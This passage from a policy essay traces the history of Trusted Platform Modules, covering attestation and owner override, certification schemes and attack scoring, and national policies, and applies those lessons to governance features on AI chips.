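By then Schoen was concentrating on attestation. *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed one new function, which would let an owner at the machine have the TPM sign a report as if its registers held values he had picked. In the toy boot sequence, the original bootloader produced a register value of 18 and the altered one produced 72. If the owner altered the bootloader himself, he could enter his password, press a button and have the TPM sign 18, and his bank would not notice the change. If a virus altered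 the bootloader, it could not press the button, so the TPM would sign 72 and the bank could warn him. A good report would mean that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge. An employer that owned its staff's computers would hold the password, so it could still check what they ran.

Schoen's 2004 comments propose several alternatives. The TPM could give the owner the private half of the attestation key, or accept a key the owner had made elsewhere, so that the owner could sign anything with it. The group could also remove attestation and keep only sealing. Schoen also suggested TPMs whose reports only specified, registered parties could verify, for organisations that needed to check each other's machines. A company could then let its parent company check its PCs without giving every website the same power.

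Schoen also proposed "slow attestations", which would take little computation to check in small numbers but a great deal in bulk. In the simplest form, the TPM mixes a secret random number into the report before signing it, and the verifier has to find the number by trial. Finding a 30-bit number would take about 540 million tries on average, or about 54 seconds on a computer that tests ten million a second. An office that checked 3,000 chips once a day would need two such computers, but a website with ten million visitors a day would need more than 6,000. Because a rich verifier could divide the search among many machines, Schoen suggested a kind of puzzle that is harder to divide. The scheme would be practical for an export authority, which would check relatively few chips.

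### The objections to override

Schoen acknowledged from the start that override had drawbacks. It would make attestation useless for preventing cheating in online games and for projects such as SETI@Home, which distribute calculations to volunteers' PCs and want to know that nobody has tampered with the results. He thought the trade-off worthwhile, since nobody had these benefits yet. Bechtold disagreed in *Owner Override and Distributed Computing*, calling the remedy "over-inclusive" because it was aimed at DRM but would also break distributed computing, where projects have good reason to identify and exclude malicious participants.

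Members of the Trusted Computing Group had a similar complaint on behalf of businesses. One company might send another its trade secrets on condition that only certain software be used to open them. With override, the recipient could break that promise without being caught, so the sender could rely on it less. A government that lets a buyer have AI chips on stated conditions is in much the same position as the sender. Schoen designed the registered-verifier scheme to address this complaint, but reported that some members were likely to find such schemes absurd because they made it more cumbersome to establish trust in a device.

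Felten sided with Schoen, judging in CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* that override would largely prevent the loss of control while preserving most of the security benefits. A reader of his post doubted that anyone needed override, predicting that hobbyists would be selling parts for falsifying reports within weeks, as they had done for games consoles. Schoen replied that people should not have to attack their own computers and that attacks on hardware cost far more than attacks on software. He added that American copyright law might deter people from selling the parts, and that later hardware might resist them better.

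Safford wrote his rebuttal a year before EFF's paper, so it doesn't respond to EFF's proposal, but it is relevant here. He insisted that the TPM's designers had not meant it to withstand attacks by its owner. The chips had no particular defences against attacks that measured their power use, radio emissions or timing, and the target for their Common Criteria evaluation did not include resistance to physical tampering. Safford meant this to be reassuring, because a chip that its owner can break is poorly suited to enforcing DRM. The same weakness counts against the 2002 TPM as a model for AI chips, because smugglers would own the chips, have money to spend on breaking them, and not be much deterred by copyright law.

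### What the designers conceded

The Trusted Computing Group never adopted override. It kept its commitment to ship TPM features switched off until the owner opted in, and Microsoft promised that users would decide which nexus could run and which functions it could use. Schoen thought the companies were using "control" very narrowly. He wrote that, in their sense, anyone who can switch a computer on and off controls it.

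The group also set out how companies should use its technology, in a document called *Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles*. The 2004 draft supported "the owner's security policy". It admitted that TPMs might shift power towards companies that own data, and asked developers not to create artificial barriers between products. It also condemned coercion, meaning the use of market power to force people to use a TPM, except where coercion was "completely appropriate". Its example was a bank that might not stay solvent for long without remote attestation.

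Schoen found this an odd example, since no bank required remote attestation at the time and banks were not failing without it. His larger objection was that most companies say their controversial decisions are necessary to stay in business. The group also could not enforce the principles, which he thought remarkable given its companies' experience in enforcing their patent licences. A chip maker would have a much better claim to the exception than any bank if its government refused to let it export chips without a location check.

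Direct anonymous attestation, introduced in version 1.2, was a more substantial concession. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, warned in *Microsoft Palladium* that Palladium's unique machine identifiers could expose people's behaviour to analysis, and compared them with the controversial serial number in Intel's Pentium processors. Safford pointed out that an owner could use a different certificate authority for each identity, or turn off the endorsement key. Microsoft wanted independent companies to act as the authorities, but conceded that these companies could still link a person's identities.

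Cryptographers from Intel, IBM and HP designed a scheme in which no authority can make that link. The TPM first generates a secret number and proves to an issuer, such as its manufacturer, that it has a genuine endorsement key. The issuer signs the secret number in disguised form, without learning it. The TPM can then prove to anyone that it holds an issuer's signature on a secret number without revealing either. It constructs a fresh proof each time, so nobody can match one proof with another, and even the issuer can't tell which TPM made a proof.

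Anonymity creates a difficulty of its own. If someone extracts the secret from one TPM and copies it into a thousand programs, each of them can pass as genuine. Every proof therefore comes with a pseudonym:

pseudonym = B^f mod p

Here f is the TPM's secret, p is a prime number that everyone uses, and B is a number derived from the name of the service. Take p = 23 and f = 7. A bank with B = 2 always sees 2^7 mod 23, which is 13, while a music shop with B = 3 always sees 3^7 mod 23, which is 2. Each service can recognise a returning TPM and notice if one is used suspiciously often, but the 13 and the 2 have no visible connection. If someone publishes the secret 7 online, both services can calculate the matching pseudonym and refuse it. The bank could find the 7 by trial with numbers this small, but actual TPMs use numbers with hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find f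 from those.

Services that don't need to recognise returning customers can use a new random B each time. Schoen welcomed the anonymity but considered it second best. A website can still turn away users for running the wrong browser without knowing who they are.

The scheme would be of little use to an export authority, which must know which chip has gone missing. It might suit an international agreement better, because inspectors who used one fixed B could count the different genuine chips that had reported without learning which company owned each one.

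### A regulator asks an AI chip for a report

Suppose an agreement requires AI developers to declare any training run above 10^26 operations. The chips count their own operations and sign the total. One developer used 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and another used 3 × 10^26 and wants to hide it.

| What happened | Report without override | Report with override |
|---|---|---|
| Developer used 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
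| Developer used 3 × 10^26 and hides it | 3 × 10^26, or no report | 8 × 10^25 |
| Intruder secretly pushed the total to 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |

With override, the regulator receives the same figure from a compliant developer and a cheating one, so the regulator can't use it to tell which is cheating. The developer can still detect an intruder, but that doesn't help the regulator check compliance.

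Location checks fail in the same way if the owner can get the chip's key. Suppose an export office has licensed some chips for one city and the buyer has moved them 3,000 kilometres away. A signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to travel from the city to the chips and back, and the buyer can't answer any faster if the key can't leave the chip. But if he has a copy of the key, he can put it on a computer in the licensed city. That computer answers in 2 milliseconds, so the office concludes that the chips are within 300 kilometres.

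Without override, the reports are useful, but the owner loses the control that Schoen defended. A chip maker could formally avoid this conflict by leasing its chips, since Schoen did not object to an organisation checking computers it owned. But the customer would then give up by contract the control that the critics had wanted the hardware to preserve.

A chip that reports only its location or a total number of operations would take less control from the owner. Schoen's examples of abuse depend on a third party learning which programs a machine runs. This chip's reports don't reveal that, so they can't be used to shut out a rival's software. But the owner must not be able to alter the firmware that counts the operations, and whoever can update that firmware can also make it report more. Stallman's warning about publishers that change the terms also applies, and a foreign buyer with several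 thousand chips already installed would have little leverage if that happened.

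## 2003–2015: An international standard, and chips certified against it

A group of companies agreed on version 1.2 of the TPM specification. More than five years later, in May 2009, it also became an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889.

Committees of national delegates usually write international standards. ISO and IEC, which publish the TPM standard, also have a shorter route for "publicly available specifications", in which an outside organisation they have approved submits a finished text and the national standards bodies vote on it. The Trusted Computing Group set up a formal liaison with the relevant subcommittee in 2007 and became an approved submitter in 2008. ISO and IEC published its four-part standard in 2009.

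The Trusted Computing Group still wrote and maintained the text, but national bodies could reject it or ask for changes. In its announcement, the group expected the TPM's new status as an international standard to encourage companies to develop more applications for it (Trusted Computing Group, 2009). The group's president, Scott Rotondo, said the status would also protect what developers had already invested.

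Countries outside the consortium's core gained some influence this way. National bodies commented on the revised 2015 edition, and members of the group's Greater China forum later proposed a way to address some of the comments. A 2020 draft therefore added encryption with SM2, a Chinese public-key algorithm. A specification for location checks on AI chips would be harder to get approved this way, because China's standards body would be voting on a feature meant to keep chips out of China.

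### From version 1.2 to TPM 2.0

The December 2015 edition of the standard contained a new design, TPM 2.0. The most important change was in the choice of algorithms. Version 1.2 had its algorithms built in. *TPMScan*, a survey of TPM 2.0 chips by Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, lists RSA and the hash function SHA-1 among the few that every version 1.2 chip needed.

The boot record in a TPM 1.2 chip depends on the hash function SHA-1, which cryptographers found in 2005 to be weaker than its designers had intended. The weakness did not let anyone forge a boot record, but it was a good reason to switch to a stronger function. TPM 1.2 chips could not switch, because their registers only had room for a SHA-1 value.

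TPM 2.0 labels each key and hash with its algorithm. A chip can keep one set of registers for SHA-1 and another for SHA-256, so old software continues to work while new software uses the stronger hash. The specification also supports elliptic curves, which give the same security as RSA with much shorter keys. The group can now add or retire an algorithm without designing a new TPM.

The drawback is that two TPMs can both follow the specification yet support different algorithms. The group publishes TPM 2.0 as a library that manufacturers choose from, and a separate document for each kind of device, such as a PC, sets the minimum that a TPM must support.

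Version 1.2 had a single tree of keys under one root key. TPM 2.0 has separate trees, including one that the computer's firmware controls, so a computer maker can use the TPM whether or not the operating system supports it. TPM 2.0 also allows more flexible rules for using a key. An owner who has sealed a disk key to the register value 18 can also require a password or a signature from a named person. An operating licence that needed approval from several parties, as CNAS suggested, could use such rules.

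The new version also weakened the commitment the group had made to its critics in 2003 to ship TPM features switched off. TPM 2.0 needs no special setup, and its commands are available whenever a TPM is present. The group presented this as a benefit to application developers, who could now rely on the TPM being ready.

A Nuvoton chip built to the older version, TPM 1.2, received its certificate in August 2019, almost four years after TPM 2.0 became the international standard, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*.

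### One chip's path to a certificate

An ISO standard describes what manufacturers should build, but someone has to examine a particular chip to find out whether it is sound. Most certified TPMs are examined under Common Criteria. A Nuvoton TPM 2.0 chip certified in 2024 shows how the scheme works.

The process began with the protection profile for TPMs in PCs. The version that applied to Nuvoton's chip was the Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2021), dated 29 September. A French laboratory, Thales/CNES, examined it, and the French agency ANSSI (2021) certified it on 30 November. The laboratory checked only that the document was complete and consistent and that its requirements would deal with the threats it listed, and nobody tested a chip at this stage.

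Nuvoton then needed a security target, which is a vendor's statement of its claims about one product. A target identifies the hardware and firmware, lists the configurations the chip ships in and explains how the chip meets each requirement. Because the profile requires "strict conformance", Nuvoton could add requirements but not leave any out. It added one, a stricter check on security at its development sites, which the group's profile did not require until the next version.

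Nuvoton also sponsored the evaluation, and a second French laboratory, Serma Safety & Security, carried it out. At this level a laboratory studies the design documents, has access to the source code, repeats some of the vendor's tests and tries to break the chip. It reports to the national certifying body, in this case ANSSI. If the vendor and the laboratory disagree about how serious an attack is, ANSSI decides.

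ANSSI issued the certificate on 17 April 2024, and it expires five years later, according to sec-certs. The chip follows revision 1.59 of the TPM 2.0 specification, from 2019. Svenda and colleagues found that the first certificates for this revision and the previous one each appeared two years after the revision was published. Of the 78 TPM firmware versions they had collected data from by mid-2023, only three followed revision 1.59. A buyer who insists on a certified TPM will therefore usually get one that is a few years behind the specification.

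The manufacturers' consortium wrote the profile and sponsored its evaluation. ANSSI, which certified the profile, also participates in the consortium's work. The industry therefore set the test that its chips had to pass, though this does not make the evaluation unsound.

### The threats in the TPM profile

The current profile is the Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM*, dated 3 December 2025. It drops SHA-1 entirely, twenty years after cryptographers found a weakness in it.

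The profile lists sixteen threats. Many involve someone making the TPM do something they aren't authorized to request, by guessing a password, replaying an old exchange or importing a key with false permissions. Others are failures of the chip itself, such as badly implemented cryptography or a malfunction that exposes data.

Two of the threats come from people with physical access to the chip. One is physical tampering by an attacker who, according to the profile, "may be a hostile user". The other is leakage through side channels such as electromagnetic emissions, power consumption and processing time. Safford had reassured critics in 2002 that the TPM had no particular defences against such attacks, but a chip that meets this profile does have them.

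The profile's only formal assumption is that someone installs and configures the TPM according to its instructions. It includes no assumption of a locked room, a guard or a limit on how long an attacker can keep the chip. This makes the profile a better model for AI chips than the early TPM's history would suggest.

The certification also relies on whoever certifies the endorsement key to follow trustworthy procedures, and on the PC's firmware to supply accurate measurements. The laboratory tests neither, because they are not part of the TPM. If the firmware sends false measurements, a certified TPM will still record and sign them as designed.

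The evaluation covers development and manufacture until the TPM ships to the computer maker, but not how the computer maker installs it or what happens to it in use. The TPM's firmware can also change after the sale. The chip must refuse updates that do not come from the vendor, but the vendor can issue updates that have not been certified. The profile requires only that users can find out whether they are running the certified version of the firmware.

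### What "EAL4+" means

EAL4 is a package of checks, and the plus sign means that the product met at least one requirement beyond the package, though the label does not show which. The TPM profile adds three requirements: a procedure for handling reports of flaws (ALC_FLR.2), the check on development sites that Nuvoton had already chosen to meet (ALC_DVS.2), and a grade for vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.4).

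Only AVA_VAN, which is graded from 1 to 5, measures how hard the product is to break. Plain EAL4 includes grade 3, which requires a product to withstand an attacker of "enhanced-basic" ability. Grade 4 raises this to "moderate" and grade 5 to "high". A product that added only the procedure for reported flaws would also be EAL4+ but no harder to break than a plain EAL4 product, so a buyer should check the AVA_VAN grade rather than rely on the plus sign.

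In 2004, the Article 29 Working Party thought trusted platforms would reach no more than EAL3, but Svenda and colleagues found 58 Common Criteria certificates for TPM 2.0 products up to 2023, all at EAL4+. None of these covered a firmware TPM from Intel or AMD, or Microsoft's Pluton. The survey's certified products all came from Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton, except for two virtual TPMs from Microsoft, which had certificates under FIPS 140. Many of the two billion devices that the Trusted Computing Group counts therefore have TPMs that no laboratory had examined under either scheme.

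Public certification documents also omit details a cautious buyer would want. Svenda and colleagues detected frequent changes in how TPMs generated keys and signatures. They searched a selection of the documents for an explanation of changes made after earlier vulnerabilities and found none.

Recognition abroad is also limited. Countries that have joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, but only up to a fairly low level. For products that meet the new TPM profile, ANSSI's *Rapport de certification EUCC-3090-2026-26* (2026) gives that level as EAL2 in its French text and EAL3 in its English one. The French figure is probably right, since it matches the arrangement's general limit. At either level, member countries don't have to accept the finding about a moderate attacker. European countries have a separate agreement that covers higher levels,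 but the United States is not part of it. American officials who wanted to rely on a European certificate for an AI chip would therefore have to decide for themselves whether to trust its most important part, the finding about a moderate attacker.

### How a laboratory scores an attack

The word "moderate" is defined by a points system, in which a laboratory that finds a way to break a chip scores the attack by the effort it takes. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out the rules for smart cards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Laboratories very probably use the same rules for TPMs, since ANSSI classes Nuvoton's chip as a microcircuit.

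The laboratory scores two phases of an attack and adds the scores. In the identification phase, an attacker develops the attack, shows that it succeeds once, and produces a script, which is a set of step-by-step instructions. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker follows the script on another copy of the chip.

Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts an AES key, a common type of encryption key, by measuring the chip's power consumption, which depends slightly on the data the chip is processing. The attacker records many encryptions and works on one byte of the key at a time. For each of the byte's 256 possible values, he predicts how the power consumption should have varied, and he keeps the value whose prediction best fits the measurements. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, so he needs to test 16 × 256 = 4,096 values. Without the measurements, he would have to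 search through about 3 × 10^38 possible keys.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **17** | **9** |

Under ENISA's definitions, an expert can invent a new technique or adapt an old one to the chip. A proficient attacker can operate the equipment and adjust its settings as the manual describes, which is enough once he has the script. "Critical" knowledge is design information that the vendor restricts to very few people.

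The attack scores 17 + 9 = 26 points. On the smart-card scale, a chip passes AVA_VAN.4 if every successful attack scores at least 25 points, and AVA_VAN.5 if every one scores at least 31. If this is the lowest-scoring successful attack on the chip, the chip passes AVA_VAN.4 but fails AVA_VAN.5. A laboratory can thus extract a chip's secret key in less than a month and still pass the chip at AVA_VAN.4, the grade the TPM profile requires.

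The pass also depends on the vendor keeping its design information secret, because six of the points are for access to that information. If someone stole and published it, the same attack would score 20, and the chip would no longer meet even grade 3, which requires 21. The chip itself would be unchanged, and its certificate might still be valid for years. A government that wants AI chips could well have the means to steal such documents.

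Keys shared by several chips are worse. ENISA generally gives no points for exploitation if the first attack reveals a master key common to all copies of the product, because the script can include the key. The attack then scores 17. This is a strong argument for giving each AI chip its own secret, as TPMs have.

Even if each chip has a separate key, the total understates how easy the attack becomes in bulk, because the work covered by the 17 points for identification is done only once. In the smuggling case that CNAS described, the buyer had 2,400 AI chips. If he had to extract a key from each, he would need up to a month to develop the attack and then up to a day per chip. With ten sets of equipment, he would finish within about nine months, including the month of development.

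The scale also measures the effort an attack takes without considering what the attacker gains. A thief who breaks a bank card gets one customer's account, and the bank can block it within days. ENISA notes that a week-long attack is impractical if the system deactivates a lost card's keys within days, but an attack on a key that the whole system uses may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A smuggled AI chip could be useful for several years, so its holder has time to try difficult attacks.

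The laboratory has less time than that. ENISA estimates about three person-months of testing for a new smart-card chip at grade 5, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. Evaluators can extrapolate from partial results to a longer attack if they can justify the calculation. But they can't be expected to find everything a well-funded team would find in two years, and researchers have since broken certified TPMs.

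Points from different scales are not comparable. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, compares the smart-card tables with those in the general Common Criteria method, which does not separate identification from exploitation. On the general scale, an attack that takes more than six months gets 19 points for time. On the smart-card scale, time adds at most 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation. Anyone who specifies a grade for an AI chip should also specify which tables the laboratory must use.

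### FIPS 140

American federal agencies ask for a different certificate, FIPS 140, which covers cryptographic modules. Laboratories check mainly that a module implements approved algorithms correctly and handles its keys properly. The physical requirements rise with the level. Level 1 requires only production-grade parts. A level 2 module must show if someone has tampered with it, for instance through a coating that nobody can remove without leaving marks. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or hard coating, and a module with a cover that opens must erase its keys when someone opens it. A level 4 module must respond to penetration from any direction and withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages.

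Svenda and colleagues found 27 FIPS certificates for TPM 2.0 products, most of them at level 2, which requires that tampering leave visible signs. Those signs are useful to an owner who wants to know whether a thief or a dishonest repairer has opened his computer. They would deter an owner from opening his own AI chip only if an inspector might check it. Level 2 could therefore support a system of inspections, but it does little for one that relies on remote reports alone.

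The scheme is changing from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3, which takes its requirements from an international standard and has a separate section on side channels. NIST, the American standards agency, approved the new version in 2019 and closed the old one to ordinary new submissions in April 2022. It scheduled the remaining 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in late September 2026. On that schedule, a TPM with only a 140-2 certificate is now acceptable in existing federal systems but not in new ones, although the chip is no easier to break than it was before the change.

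### The group's own certification

The Trusted Computing Group runs its own certification programme, which covers compliance with the specification as well as security. Compliance matters because a TPM could resist every attack in the profile and still format a key incorrectly, which would stop other companies' software from working with it. For security, the programme relies on Common Criteria evaluations instead of repeating the laboratories' work.

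The programme has to keep up with the specification. In 2026 the group published guidance for buyers on TPMs that can withstand attacks by quantum computers. The guidance distinguishes "PQC-ready" TPMs from "PQC-upgradable" ones, and the group plans to certify TPMs against the new requirements, according to The Quantum Insider's *TCG Defines Requirements for PQC-Ready Trusted Platform Modules*. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* reports that the requirements come from version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification. But the protection profile that ANSSI certified in April 2026 covers only versions 1.59 and 1.83. Its certificate is valid for twenty years, so it will probably outlast several versions of the specification.

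### A newer profile that excludes the owner

Chip makers would probably build a governance feature into the AI chip or its package, so a TPM on its own chip is not a close physical match. A newer profile, the DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025), is written for security hardware inside a larger device, such as the protected processor in a phone. The group, which includes Google, Samsung, two testing laboratories and the American and British certification authorities, first published the profile in 2020 and added quantum-resistant cryptography in November 2025.

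The document covers much the same functions as the TPM profile, including protected keys and, as an option, signed reports on the state of the device, though nothing in it presents it as a successor. A vendor can have the component evaluated once and reuse the evidence for every device that contains an identical one. This would suit AI chip makers, who often release new chips.

| | TPM profile (December 2025) | Dedicated security components (November 2025) |
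|---|---|---|
| Typical form | Separate chip on the motherboard | Part of a larger device |
| Can the holder be the attacker? | Yes, a "hostile user" | No |
| Physical access | No stated limit | No prolonged access without supervision |
| Vulnerability analysis | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.1 |
| Extra requirements | Vendor may add them | Not allowed |

The profile for dedicated components lists hardware attacks among its threats, including probing and deliberately induced faults. But it assumes that someone will revoke the credentials of a lost or stolen device, leaving a thief little time to profit from it. It therefore concludes that the "device owner is not seen as an attacker". This is sensible for a phone, because the owner wants to protect his keys and will report a theft.

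None of that reasoning holds for a smuggled AI chip. The holder is the attacker, can keep the chip indefinitely, and won't report a problem. The vulnerability analysis is also at the lowest grade, in which a laboratory looks mainly for publicly known weaknesses and tests whether an attacker of basic ability could exploit them.

A government could not fix this by asking Nvidia to meet the profile and add AVA_VAN.5. The profile requires "exact conformance", so a vendor may not add requirements from outside it. This rule makes certificates from different countries easier to compare, but it means an AI chip with a hostile owner would need its own profile.

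### Drafting a profile for AI chips

The TPM profile would be the better starting point because it already treats the user as a possible attacker. It would need a higher vulnerability grade, AVA_VAN.5, which ENISA's guidance treats as normal for smart cards, and it would need to cover threats that a TPM does not face. For example, a chip's holder might stop the clock that ends an operating licence, or rewire the chip so that it computes without its security module.

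The export authority or treaty body that relies on the reports should write this list of threats, or at least approve it. PC makers could reasonably let their own consortium write the TPM profile, because they and their customers mostly wanted the same protection. However, a chip maker whose customers dislike a location check would have a reason to prefer a profile that is easy to meet.

A certificate would apply to one version of the chip's firmware. Through attestation, the chip can report which version it is running, and the authority can compare that with the certificate. But if the maker releases a new version to fix a security hole, a laboratory will need time to examine it. Until then, the authority must either accept firmware that nobody outside the company has checked or ask buyers to keep running firmware with a known hole. It would be wise to settle the rule for such cases before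 the first chips are sold.

The certificate would also apply only to stated configurations. A TPM can leave the factory with no endorsement key, with a key, or with a key and its certificate, and the security target must describe each case the vendor offers. A location check would require both the key and its certificate, because the exporter has to know which key belongs to which chip. An evaluation that stopped where the TPM's does would also end too early, because AI chips pass from the manufacturer to companies that build boards and servers, and then to data centres. A dishonest buyer could exploit any step at which someone can replace the security module or load new keys.

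Chip makers could reduce the repeated work by putting the governance functions in a small module and keeping it unchanged for several generations of chips, as the profile for dedicated components encourages. A laboratory would then examine the module thoroughly once, but would still need to examine its connection to the processor in every new chip, because an owner who can't break the module will try to cut it off.

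## 2006–2026: From an optional part to a condition for running Windows

Windows first made use of the TPM in BitLocker, a disk-encryption feature that Microsoft released with Windows Vista at the end of 2006. BitLocker grew out of the "secure startup" that survived Palladium. It encrypts the disk and seals the disk key with the TPM. (Researchers later got round this on laptops they could open.)

BitLocker gave buyers a reason to want a TPM, though not a compelling one. Microsoft included BitLocker only in Vista's Enterprise and Ultimate editions. It also works without a TPM, as Microsoft still notes in its table of Windows features, because the owner can keep the key on a USB stick. A TPM removes the need for the stick and adds a check on the boot software.

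Companies also had to plan for motherboard failures. Ali (2007), in *New DoD encryption mandate*, pointed out on a cryptography mailing list that someone then has to restore the keys to a new computer, so a company with thousands of laptops needs software to back up and move the keys. He knew of a large company, which he did not name, that had chosen to ignore the TPM.

### The Pentagon buys ahead of need

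The US Department of Defense was a keener customer. After government offices and companies lost a string of laptops that held personal data, the department responded with a memo on 3 July 2007, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*. The memo mainly ordered the encryption of all unpublished data on portable devices. Its fourth paragraph also required every new computer, from servers to handhelds, to include a TPM of version 1.2 or higher wherever the technology was available. An office that bought a computer without one had to justify the purchase in writing.

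The Department of Defense wanted the TPM mostly for software that did not exist yet, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) said that many future products would use it. The department did not then allow staff to protect this data with BitLocker, because BitLocker lacked FIPS 140-2 validation. A new Pentagon laptop had to have a TPM, but its user could not rely on the one Windows feature that made much use of it.

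The memo required validation for the encryption software but dropped a planned requirement that the TPM be certified. Six months earlier, Nextgov's *DOD seeks commercial encryption software* (2007) had reported that the policy would require certification by the National Information Assurance Partnership, the American body that oversees Common Criteria evaluations.

The order probably did more to keep TPMs in business PCs than to introduce them, though its effect on the market is hard to judge. By March 2008 the department thought that TPMs were already standard on most new computers, and some of the armed services had begun to require them on their own.

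### Hundreds of millions of idle chips

Every published estimate of how many TPMs are in use worldwide comes from their promoters. The Trusted Computing Group (2012) said TPMs were in "hundreds of millions of endpoints" and was planning a February 2013 workshop called "Billions of Secure Endpoints in 10 Years". It wrote of "billions of devices" by 2020 and over two billion in 2025. These figures are not a reliable measure of growth, because "billions" in 2020 should mean at least two billion, which would leave little growth over the next five years even though Microsoft required TPMs in new PCs throughout. The order of magnitude is plausible, since Microsoft reported more than a billion Windows users in 2021.

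These figures don't show how many TPMs people used, but indirect evidence suggests that most were idle for years. The Trusted Computing Group had promised in 2003 to ship TPM features switched off, so an owner who wanted them had to find the right setting in the firmware and then take ownership of the chip, which most people don't do for a feature they have never heard of. When Microsoft made Windows Server 2012 set up the TPM automatically, the group expected this to make the chip "significantly more useful to IT managers", which suggests that it had not been very useful before.

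Home users had even less to do with the TPM. In April 2016, CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* described TPMs as available for years but mostly on business PCs. Five years later, many people first heard of the TPM the week Microsoft announced Windows 11, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Windows 11 requirement of TPM 2.0*. After seventeen years of buying TPMs, the Pentagon was still buying them partly for future use. The NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) recommends them for "current and future use cases".

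### Germany objects to losing control

German politicians had taken an early interest in the TPM. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (2003) records the government's answers to questions from the opposition Christian Democrats. The matter became more pressing when Microsoft released Windows 8 and prepared to make the TPM compulsory. 3DCenter's *Trusted Computing ist ab 2015 Pflicht für neue PCs mit Windows 8.1* (2013) reported that certified Windows machines would need TPM 2.0 from 2015, apparently switched on from the start.

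The German Federal Government's *Federal Government White Paper on Trusted Computing and Secure Boot* (2012) supported both technologies in principle, on condition that owners had complete control. Secure Boot is a firmware feature that prevents a bootloader from starting without an accepted signature, so unlike a TPM it blocks software. The government wanted devices to arrive with the features switched off, and an owner who later switched them off again should keep everything that did not depend on them. For its own computers, it also required that nobody could force a public body to give up even partial control to a third party outside the administration. The FSFE (2012), the European sister of Stallman's Free Software Foundation, welcomed the paper for adopting one of its main demands.

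Unlike the Pentagon, the German government insisted on certification. It wanted every TPM to have a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ with resistance to a moderate attacker, and would allow only certified TPMs in security-critical networks. In its view, only discrete TPMs qualified at the time. Weis and Bogk (2004), two critics of the technology, quoted an earlier government statement that the module's functions had to be clearly identifiable and testable. They contrasted this requirement with a chip in IBM's notebooks that combined a TPM with the controllers for the keyboard, mouse, printer and floppy drive.

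The dispute reached the newspapers in August 2013, a few weeks after the first leaks about American surveillance. The website of the weekly *Die Zeit* had obtained internal papers from the German economics ministry. Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013) quotes a passage calling trusted computing in this form "unacceptable for the federal administration and the operators of critical infrastructure". The *Zeit* reporter himself suggested that TPM 2.0 might be a back door for the American National Security Agency. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Seeks Calm On German Security Panic Over Windows 8* pointed out that the German government had not claimed this.

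The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) then issued a statement, which most English-speaking readers learned of through Reuters' *Windows 8 PCs vulnerable to cyber threats, warns German agency* (2013). Reuters reported the agency's warning that the new technology might make PCs more vulnerable, including to sabotage. It quoted the phrase "a loss of control" and said the BSI had not specified how this could happen.

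The BSI was not warning the public, companies or the federal administration against using Windows 8. The German original of its statement is clear on this, though *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?* (Trent, 2013) reprinted it in a clumsy machine translation. The BSI thought using Windows 8 with a TPM could make some people considerably safer if they could not or did not want to look after their own security and trusted the manufacturer to do it.

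The BSI did, however, explain its concern for government and critical infrastructure. A mistake by the hardware maker, Microsoft or the owner could leave a computer unable to start, perhaps permanently, and an outsider could cause the same failure deliberately. This risk to availability would exist even if nobody had built a back door. Bernhard Reiter, whose software company sometimes worked for the BSI, thought that describing this risk was also a kind of warning, but a far narrower one than the press had reported.

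Microsoft answered that PC makers could turn the TPM off, so customers could buy computers with it disabled. In 2016, however, Microsoft began requiring PC makers to ship new models with the TPM switched on. The BSI's *SiSyPHuS Win10* later reported a smaller loss of control in practice. The ordinary settings of Windows 10 give users no way to enter the TPM's owner password, and if someone has taken ownership of the TPM under Linux, Windows does not treat it as trustworthy. Windows is therefore in effect the TPM's "owner" on a Windows PC.

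### China writes its own standard

The German government thought that "going it alone" had little chance of success and worked for its conditions inside the Trusted Computing Group. China had a large enough market to specify its own component, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which does a similar job with Chinese algorithms: SM2 for public-key cryptography, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. China's state cryptography authority issued GM/T 0013-2012, a standard for testing the module's interface, on 22 November 2012, three days after Germany published its white paper.

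China also kept foreign chips out. *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China*, slides presented in Washington in November 2015, states that only state-certified products could be sold or used in the country and that no foreign encryption products were lawful. The slides list TPM chips among the products covered but exempt software and firmware. Read literally, the rules made a discrete TPM from Germany's Infineon illegal without Chinese certification, but may have allowed a firmware TPM inside an Intel processor.

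In practice, some customers in mainland China seem to have been able to use TPMs. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* says that a server's integrated TPM is not supported for mainland customers, but that they can install an adapter with either a Chinese module or a TPM. The law has since loosened somewhat. The encryption law that took effect in January 2020 requires import licences for some products that concern national security or the public interest, but exempts those in mass consumer goods, according to the law firm Han Kun.

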